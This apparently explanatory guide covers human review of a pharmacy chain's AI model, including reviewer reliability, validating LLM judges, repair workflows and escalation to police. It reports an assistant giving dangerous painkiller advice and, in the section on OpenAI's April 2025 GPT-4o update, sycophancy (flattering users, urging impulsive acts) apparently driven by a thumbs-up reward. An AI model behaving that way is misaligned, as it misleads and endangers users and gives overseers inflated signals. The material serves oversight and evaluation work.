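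After that, the chain can add known-answer items to the queue. These are traces with an established verdict, which reviewers can't tell apart from the rest. If a pharmacist gets 18 of 20 right, her true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the pass mark is 18, someone who is right 80% of the time has a one in five chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a one in three chance of failing. With 90 right out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. A pharmacist who reads 80 traces a day, one in 20 of them a known-answer item, would need 25 working days to review 100 known-answer items.

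The chain should test each pharmacist on about as many failures as good conversations and report her results on the two groups separately. In a typical set of 20 flagged conversations, about 17 are fine, so a pharmacist who passes everything would score 17.

The answers also have to be beyond reasonable dispute. For one dataset, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used test questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed. Questions like these can reveal inattention but give little evidence of skill on hard cases. If the chain used the assistant's question about self-harm as a known-answer item, it would only penalize the pharmacists who disagreed with whoever wrote the answer.

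### Second opinions

Suppose three pharmacists are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 61.4% of conversations, and exactly two are right on another 32.5%. The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, though much of this gain is lost when the pharmacists make the same mistakes.

| Each pharmacist's mistakes | How often two pharmacists agree | How often the majority is right |
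| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 75% | 94% |
| Two thirds on conversations that all three get wrong | 91% | 89% |
| All on the same conversations | 100% | 85% |

A team that looked only at agreement would choose the bottom row, where the second and third readings are worthless.

Reading every conversation three times would limit the chain to 133 a day. If it asks for a third reading only when the first two pharmacists disagree, it gets the same majority verdicts and can cover about 177. The third reader can also be a senior pharmacist who adjudicates, or settles the disagreement. If she is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 96.5%, but she never sees the 2% of conversations that both colleagues got wrong. She should record why they disagreed as well as who was right, so that a gap in the rubric isn't mistaken for a reviewer's error.

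Very subjective scores need more readers. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counseling sessions. On most scales, one expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, while the average across a panel of eight to ten had a reliability of around 0.8. On one scale, these reliabilities were only 0.03 and 0.30. The paper treats the averages as descriptive because different experts rated different sessions. With ten readers for each conversation, the pharmacy could judge 40 conversations a day, so it could use this method only for a small reference set.

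The votes don't have to count equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates without knowing the right answers. It starts by treating the majority verdicts as the truth and measures how often each reviewer departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation is a failure, measures the reviewers against the new probabilities, and repeats this until the numbers settle. The calculation for one conversation is:

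odds of failure = *p*/(1 − *p*) × the product, over all reviewers, of P(verdict | failure)/P(verdict | good)

Suppose pharmacist A catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good conversations, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly fail 10%. A fails a flagged conversation, and B and C pass it. With a prior failure rate of 14%, the odds are:

(0.14/0.86) × (0.90/0.02) × (0.40/0.90)² = 1.45

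That is a 59% probability of failure, so A's verdict outweighs the other two.

The method generally needs at least three reviewers who judge the same traces, because pass/fail verdicts from two reviewers provide only three independent numbers to estimate five unknowns. The method also assumes that each trace has one true label and that reviewers make mistakes independently. If reviewers B and C learned the same outdated rule, the method may rate them as accurate and reviewer A as erratic. Known-answer items reduce this risk because their correct labels don't depend on the reviewers' votes.

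### Deference to the automated verdict

If the review screen displays the judge's score, a pharmacist's verdict may partly repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions by theme. For one set of quotations, the majority labels of people who worked unaided overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40%, compared with 81% to 87% for people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Showing the suggestions didn't save any time, but it raised GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the human labels, from 0.47 to 0.79 although the model hadn't changed. A company that checks its judge against reviewers who have seen the judge's scores could likewise overestimate the judge's accuracy.

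Experts may resist wrong suggestions better than crowdworkers, but they are still influenced by them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't transfer directly to a hospital.

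A convincing source makes bad advice harder to resist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a model's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the model was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support it, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the model, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, a pharmacy whose judge quotes a leaflet to justify its scores should expect reviewers to accept some wrong scores for this reason.

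The design of the screen also affects how many errors reviewers mark. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong marked fewer. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules, as reviewers must do with a rubric. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment and adds that the size of such effects appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

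The pharmacy's reviewers write an explanation only when they fail a conversation, so the same effect could lead them to pass more conversations. Beck and colleagues found that the extra work also reduced wrongful corrections, so overall accuracy didn't fall. But wrongly passing a conversation usually does the pharmacy more harm than wrongly failing one, so it should ask for a line of explanation for passes too.

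The simplest way to guard against the pharmacist deferring to the judge is to have her record a verdict before she sees its score. She can then change her verdict, and the chain keeps both versions. It can use the first to check the judge and the final one to help the customer.

Reviewers may miss many errors even when they know they are looking for an AI's mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the chain's pharmacists caught 30% of failures, a $3 review would be worthwhile only when the chance of failure was above 16.7%, and the average flag is less likely than that to be a failure.

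### Rare failures and tired reviewers

People tend to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the displays and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. Professionals weren't significantly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

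The effect could go the other way when people judge conversations instead of searching pictures. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, they started to include more doubtful cases in it. A pharmacist might likewise start to fail replies that are merely clumsy as the assistant improves. The chain can detect a shift in either direction by tracking results on known-answer items.

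Those items may also help reviewers find real failures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

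The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the extra ones, so the pharmacy's known failures should include dangerous advice as well as wrong opening hours. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, telling people after every trial whether they were right was associated with a stronger bias toward answering "absent", probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The chain should therefore tell pharmacists about failures they missed, but not confirm every correct pass.

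It should also shuffle the day's 100 unflagged conversations in with the 300 flagged ones and hide which are which. Only about 0.2% of the unflagged conversations are failures, so a pharmacist who read them as a separate batch would soon expect to find nothing. About 10% of the conversations in the mixed queue are failures.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people, after a quarter of the displays, whether their thoughts had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The evidence comes from people's own reports during a dull task with letters. If the finding applies to review queues, shorter sessions may help more than a better mix of cases.

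Quality can also decline over weeks. In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. They had trained together beforehand, but their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of the same label. Tweet length didn't explain the decline, and some later batches coincided with university deadlines, so tiredness or distraction is a plausible cause.

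The same data contained real ambiguity. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", often over indirect political remarks that people can fairly read either way. When all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they labeled it more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that working at the same time improves quality. But people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be talking to each other, so it would be risky to copy the schedule just to raise kappa.

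*BanglaMemeX* (2026) had its annotators work in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with 10- to 15-minute breaks, and label about 40 to 50 memes a day. In a trial, they had reported becoming less attentive beyond that number. The project didn't compare this schedule with another, so its figures are only a starting point. The pharmacy would need eight pharmacists a day to read its 400 conversations at 50 each.

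### Reviewers who use a model to do the work

A tired or underpaid reviewer may paste the conversation into a chatbot and copy its answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100 researchers, 44 had noticed workers using LLMs. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of workers use LLMs for writing tasks. Nine of the researchers surveyed admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

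The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. A review team that collects only pass/fail verdicts has no writing style to check. Known-answer items may not reveal AI use either, because a good model may get them right. The chain could check whether a pharmacist's verdicts match a particular model's much more often than her colleagues' do, but a high match rate would only be a reason to talk to her.

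The damage is worst when her chatbot resembles the chain's judge, because their shared mistakes inflate the judge's estimated recall. The best prevention is probably a workload that people can manage honestly. If pharmacists find a model useful, the chain can provide one that opens only after they have recorded their own verdict.

### Disturbing material

Some of the pharmacy's customers write about overdoses, self-harm or abuse, and someone has to read those messages. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said their work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Reading text alone can also cause harm. In 2023, four Kenyan workers who had labeled violent and sexual passages for an OpenAI contractor told *Time* that the work had left them mentally scarred. These cases show that the risk is serious, but not how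 common the harm is among people who review chatbot conversations.

Before reviewers take the job, the chain should tell them what they might read, and it should let them decline distressing conversations without losing pay. It can also rotate people through the most distressing queue, limit their hours there, blur images until a reviewer chooses to view them, and pay for counseling. The screen can hide the judge's score and still warn a pharmacist that the next conversation mentions suicide.

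Some quality controls expose reviewers to more distressing material. Double review requires two people to read each distressing conversation, and a known-answer item may show an old one to every reviewer. Both are worth using where a missed case could lead to a death, but the chain shouldn't apply them at a fixed rate out of habit. Speed targets are a bad idea in this queue because a reviewer who is upset or rushed may skim the conversations that most need careful reading.

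### Keeping disagreement on record

Most systems store one label for each trace, usually a majority verdict or an average. Jafari and colleagues argue that in mental health this erases the experts' views. If one psychiatrist wants the chatbot to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line immediately and another wants it to keep the user talking first, the average of their scores may be highest for a halfway reply that neither would give. A model trained on the averages could learn to give that reply. They recommend methods that learn from the disagreement instead of removing it.

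Even when reviewers really disagree, the operator still has to decide what the assistant should do. An unhappy customer gets one answer, and the assistant either asks about self-harm or doesn't. If the operator doesn't choose, the decision is left to chance or to whichever reviewer happened to open the conversation.

This is a good argument for having a decision rule, but not for deleting the verdicts behind the decision. The chain can store each pharmacist's verdict and reason, and apply different rules for different purposes. A single well-reasoned fail for safety might be enough to ring a customer, because a call takes little effort and the harm could be severe. Closing someone's account should require more agreement. A majority label would discard one fail among five verdicts, which is useful information even though it doesn't mean a 20% chance of harm.

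Some dissenting verdicts are mistakes rather than differences of opinion. If a pharmacist overlooks a sentence about blood pressure tablets, for example, storing her verdict as an alternative perspective only adds noise to the data. Reviewers' written reasons help to separate such mistakes from real disagreement.

Suppose the chief pharmacist decides that the assistant should ask about self-harm, and adds this to the rubric. From then on, a reviewer who fails a response for asking the question is making an error under the rubric, even if she still thinks the policy is wrong. Verdicts given before the rubric changed were not errors. If customers start to abandon the chat when the question appears, the chief pharmacist can check the reviewers' objections to see who predicted this.

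## Turning findings into engineering changes

Reviews improve the assistant only if somebody changes it in response. Braintrust's *How to run human-in-the-loop evals for LLM apps* (2026) describes a common failure in which reviewers score outputs in a spreadsheet or separate labeling tool and their findings never reach the tests, release decisions or monitoring. Braintrust sells software that connects these, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible.

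A colleague at the pharmacy has rung the customer who asked about ibuprofen, but the assistant may still give the same advice to the next person who asks.

### From verdict to repair

The pharmacist who failed the conversation also gives it a severity level, which determines who hears about it and how fast they must act. The chain might choose these levels and deadlines:

| Level | Meaning | Who hears about it | Contain within | Repair within |
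| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Could seriously hurt somebody | Engineer on call and a senior pharmacist | 2 hours | 3 days |
| 2 | Costs customers money, time or access to a medicine | The team that runs the feature | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| 3 | Wrong or clumsy, with little effect | Readers of a weekly list | No deadline | When a pattern appears |

The ibuprofen answer is level 1. A pharmacist should set the level because she can judge the danger. An engineer who has to meet the deadline would be tempted to choose a less severe level. One named engineer is then responsible for the finding until it is closed.

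She first adds a few lines of code that send a message to a pharmacist if it mentions a painkiller together with another medicine or a long-term condition. This rule is crude and will refer some harmless questions, but it stops the bad advice while she looks for the cause.

She also searches the past 30 days for similar conversations, looking for "ibuprofen", its brand names and misspellings, and messages whose embeddings are close to the original's. She finds 240 conversations, which take less than a day to review. The pharmacists read them all and find 72 in which the assistant answered the question itself. They phone every customer they can identify. Reading a random sample of 60 would have given a fair estimate of the failure rate, but would have left about three quarters of those customers without a warning.

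### Finding the cause

The same bad answer can have several causes, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | What the engineer would find | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing document | The assistant retrieved nothing about blood pressure tablets | Add the leaflet or repair the search |
| Prompt | The right leaflet, but instructions that didn't cover the question | Reword the instructions |
| Model | The right leaflet and clear instructions, which the model ignored | Change the model or check its answers with code |
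| Tool | A failed look-up of the customer's prescriptions | Repair the look-up and stop the assistant from answering without it |
| Policy | No rule, or a rule that pharmacists think is wrong | Ask the chief pharmacist for a decision |

Braintrust recommends scoring the individual steps of a trace as well as the final answer, because an engineer who sees only a low score for the answer could try to fix the wrong part of the system.

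The engineer can test a suspected cause by replaying the conversation with one thing changed. The chain's instructions tell the assistant to refer questions about combining prescription medicines, but customers can buy ibuprofen without a prescription. With the original instructions, the assistant gives the bad answer in 14 of 20 replays. Adding a leaflet on blood pressure tablets reduces that to 13, while deleting the word "prescription" from the instructions instead reduces it to zero, so the instructions were the main cause. A single replay would have proved little, because the assistant answered correctly six times even with the original instructions.

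### Regression tests and live traffic

A regression test reruns an old failure on each new version of a product to check that it hasn't come back. The engineer removes the customer's details from the conversation and writes down the required behavior, which is to refer the question to a pharmacist and give no dose. She adds ten rewordings with other painkillers. A colleague writes five more and doesn't show them to her, so that she can't fit the assistant's instructions to their wording. The set also needs questions that the assistant should answer itself, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food. Otherwise, an assistant that referred every question would pass.

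Each test has to run several times because the assistant's answers vary. If a new version gives the bad answer 10% of the time, one run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and 20 runs have a 12% chance of all missing it. Braintrust's software can block a release when scores fall below a threshold, but an average score is the wrong measure for dangerous failures. A version that failed only the 16 painkiller tests in a set of 500 would still pass 97%. The chain should require a new version to pass every level 1 test.

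Real customers may ask in ways the test set doesn't cover. About eight a day ask this kind of question, so for two weeks a pharmacist can check each reply before it goes out. The engineer has to remove her emergency filter first, or the assistant will never answer these questions. At the old failure rate, about 34 of the 112 replies in those two weeks would fail. If none fail, the new rate is probably below 3%, and she can close the finding.

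### Rolling back or waiting for a pattern

Rolling back, or restoring the previous version, is the right response to a severe fault that arrived with a recent change. It wouldn't have helped with ibuprofen, because the word "prescription" had been in the instructions since launch. But suppose that the day after a release, the assistant tells a customer who missed her blood thinner to take a double dose, and the engineer can reproduce the answer on the new version but not on the old one. That one case is enough to justify a rollback, because the chain would lose a few days of improvements, while someone could die if it waited for a second case.

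The chain should wait for a pattern before acting on stiff replies or replies the pharmacists disagree about. To recognize a pattern, it has to know how much its figures vary by chance. On a normal day the pharmacists fail about 42 of 300 randomly chosen flags, with a standard deviation of six, so an alarm set at 54 would go off about once a month with nothing wrong. The weekly total varies proportionally less, and a rise of 15% would seldom be chance. The chain should set these limits before a release, since people who have worked on a new version for months will find reasons to keep it.

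### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had internal experts talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

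*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the objection in more detail. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found the new version off, and too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

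OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' "subjective flags", as it calls them, were reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and it now says this was the wrong call.

The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to the new version daily, but flattery could explain that too.

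Still, a vague feeling is a poor reason to block an update. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and this case is famous because they were right. The company could have measured the problem by showing testers 100 unlabeled pairs of replies, one from each version, and asking which reply flattered the user more. If they had picked the new version 70 times, the result would have been very unlikely to be due to chance. The test would probably have taken a day or two.

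After the launch, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback didn't fully fix the problem. It restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them and report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. A team that rolls back should therefore run its new regression test on the restored version.

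OpenAI staff gave different explanations of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The post-mortem emphasizes training changes that each looked beneficial but together seem to have weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Both explanations may be partly right, and they point to different repairs. A company can rewrite a system message in an evening, but OpenAI later noted that doing so changes a model's behavior less than further training does.

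In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behavior, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

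OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a large drop in sycophancy. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The offline result calls for some caution because OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the scoring missed a subtle kind of flattery, training would not correct it and a test with the same scoring would not detect it.

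It is harder to tell whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company is willing to hold back a model for safety, but it may still give less weight to an objection about tone.

### Checking the automated judge

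The chain can also use its pharmacists' verdicts to check and improve the automated judge. It needs to measure both the share of failures that the judge misses and the share of good conversations that it flags. Overall accuracy isn't useful here, because a judge that passed every conversation would be right 99% of the time on ordinary traffic. The chain also needs the two error rates to correct its estimated failure rate.

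It should measure them on held-out traces that engineers didn't use when they adjusted the judge's prompt. Hoover and Potts recommend 100 to 200 annotated traces for improving a judge, but that is too few to measure its recall well. If 14% of 200 traces are failures and the engineers hold out half, the held-out set has 14 failures. A judge that catches 11 of them could have a true recall from 49% to 95%. Narrowing that range to about eight points either way takes around 100 failures, which the chain can collect over several weeks from complaints and random checks as well as flags.

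The team also needs to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Suppose two pharmacists each catch 80% of failures and pass 95% of good conversations, the same rates as the chain's judge. If their mistakes are independent, any two of the three will agree on about 79% of a balanced test set. A team that required 90% agreement would reject a judge that was as accurate as its pharmacists.

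### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a pass-or-fail test for a model. It requires at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For example, pharmacists A, B and C might each review the same 100 conversations, which the judge also scores.

1. Leave out A. For each conversation, count how many of B and C agree with A's verdict and how many agree with the judge's.
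2. Give the judge a win if its count is at least as high as A's, and give A a win if hers is at least as high as the judge's. A tie is a win for both.
3. Work out each one's share of wins. If the judge does better on 6 conversations, A does better on 9 and they tie on 85, the judge wins 91% and A wins 94%.
4. Subtract an allowance, *ε*, from A's share, because the judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 0.2, A's share drops to 74%. A t-test then checks whether the judge's 91% is reliably higher, which it is here.
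5. Repeat the comparison for B and C, and adjust the results for the fact that there are three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

At least one of six models passed with some form of prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. The results also varied within a task. Every model tested on images of skin lesions passed on questions about color but struggled with those about shape. The pharmacy should therefore test its judge separately on each dimension of the rubric.

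The result depends largely on the allowance, *ε*. Nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, which makes sense for tone. The chain should set a much smaller one for safety, since 0.2 would accept a judge that did clearly worse than a pharmacist. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a team can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons.

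Rare failures cause a more serious problem. Suppose 14% of the test conversations are failures, the three pharmacists have the error rates above, and the judge marks every conversation as a pass. Pharmacist A does better than this judge on about 7% of conversations and worse on about 4%. The difference of three points is far below the allowance of 20, so a useless judge easily passes the test. Calderon and colleagues point out the same flaw in a set of summaries where 89% of the majority scores were the top score. They correct for it by giving rare labels more weight, so that passes and fails count equally overall. At the pharmacy, this raises the difference to about 21 points, and the judge would normally fail the test.

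The test also works best when the same people label every item, which is awkward for pharmacists who work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) requires at least three human verdicts on each item, but different people can label different items. A program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human verdicts for each and replaces one with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), after allowing for chance. For the three pharmacists, alpha is 0.52, so the largest acceptable fall is about 0.05. The judge that passes everything would lower alpha to about 0.2 and fail without any reweighting, so this test is the better choice for most review queues.

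Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with the default prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. On one set of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 items were often enough, although pass/fail labels need more. A model that answers at random can start to pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2, which rules out using the test on the pharmacy's ordinary traffic.

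Passing either test shows only that the judge is roughly as good as another reviewer from the same group, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the group can also pass.

### Circular checks

A judge can look better than it is if reviewers see its output first, as happened with GPT-4 in the experiment with crowdworkers. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 failures, and a pharmacist working alone would catch 80% of them. If she sees the judge's scores and defers to it on half of the failures where she would have disagreed, she catches 72 of the 80 that the judge caught and 8 of the 20 that it missed. The judge caught 72 of the 80 failures she found, so its measured recall is 90%, although its true recall is 80%.

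Reviewers who check only the cases the judge flagged cannot see the failures it missed. Suppose the judge flags conversations that score below 0.5, and an engineer lowers that threshold to 0.3. A larger share of the flags are now real failures, but recall falls from 80% to 50%. The pharmacists reviewing the conversations could detect that drop only by also checking unflagged ones.

The GPT-5 System Card contains a partial example. OpenAI used a model to find factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and people who independently checked claims agreed with it 75% of the time. But the model had chosen the claims, so the agreement rate doesn't account for false statements it never extracted. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is a good reason to use the model, although the comparison leaves out any errors that both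 missed.

### Measuring whether the loop works

There seem to be few published measurements of how much human review improves a live product. Braintrust, and Hoover and Potts, explain how to turn reviews into tests and better judges, but they give no before-and-after results for any product.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behavior by 65% to 80%. This is a large reduction, but it reflects everything that went into the update, not only the experts' work. OpenAI also defined the desired behavior itself and used LLM graders for the addendum's safety evaluations.

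The pharmacy could isolate the effect of its reviews by randomly choosing half of its level 3 findings to repair this month and leaving the rest until next month. If the repaired failures become rarer and the others don't, the reviews are working. It shouldn't delay repairs to anything dangerous.

The chain can track a few simple measures for routine monitoring, but a team under pressure can improve any of them without improving the assistant.

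| Measure | How a team could game it | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to repair | Close findings early or give difficult ones a lower severity | Have a pharmacist recheck a random sample of closed findings and severity levels |
| Recurrence | Count only near-identical conversations, or stop looking | Define each failure by its cause and read a fixed number of similar conversations |
| Share of findings repaired | Record only the easy ones | Compare the list of findings with the pharmacists' verdicts |
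| Regression tests passed | Fit the prompt to the tests or delete awkward ones | Keep some tests secret and require a pharmacist's approval for deletions |

Average time to repair can mislead even if nobody is cheating. If engineers repair six findings in two days each and leave four open for two months, the average is two days because it covers only closed findings. The share repaired by the deadline, 60%, is more informative because it also counts the four open findings.

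The figure also depends on what counts as a repair. OpenAI finished withdrawing the GPT-4o update about four days after its full release, but the version it restored was sycophantic too. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, came out about 15 weeks after the update.

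## Deciding when to alert someone outside the company

When the danger is what a customer may do next, fixing the assistant doesn't help. Suppose a woman tells the pharmacy's assistant at 11 p.m. that she has swallowed a whole pack of sleeping tablets. A pharmacist who sees the message in time should call an ambulance. An unnecessary ambulance trip is much less serious than a death, and the chain probably has the woman's address from her prescriptions.

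The decision is much harder when a user seems to threaten someone else. The company would be reporting its own customer to the police, often based only on text. OpenAI has had to publicly defend such a decision since February 2026, when an 18-year-old whose account it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI described its process on April 28, 2026:

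1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
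4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A ban doesn't depend on the last two steps. Most bans for violence involve only OpenAI and the user, who can appeal. OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

It makes sense to save the specialists for a few cases, but each step can miss dangerous ones. If the software flags 70% of users who are planning violence, reviewers escalate 90% of those and investigators recognize 80% of what reaches them, the police learn of only about half of these users.

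OpenAI's post doesn't include the structured criteria. Keeping them private is defensible, since users could learn which words to avoid. But a few invented examples with rulings would show outsiders roughly how OpenAI applies the criteria without revealing much about them.

### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

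Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public, then gave it to the police.

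O'Leary's letter doesn't explain why OpenAI could find that account afterwards but not before, or say whether Van Rootselaar discussed violence there. If she did, the software that detects violent content may have failed, along with the software that detects returning users. Otherwise, June 2025 was probably the company's best chance to act.

### Confirmed facts and disputed claims

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban and the second account. It has also said it considered alerting the police, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in March. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

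AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about how the company reported violence. This suggests wider disagreement inside the company, but it doesn't establish what anyone recommended about this account.

The more serious claims come from lawsuits. A victim's family sued in British Columbia in March, and families of seven victims sued in California in April. One of the April suits alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Thirty people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in San Francisco on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The new complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles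 public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision. It does so "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes the claim but doesn't know it firsthand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. Whether the investigators recommended a referral matters more than who overruled them, but Kwon doesn't address this in the statement Bond quotes. If they did recommend one, staff recognized the danger under the old rule, and a better rule alone would not have fixed the problem.

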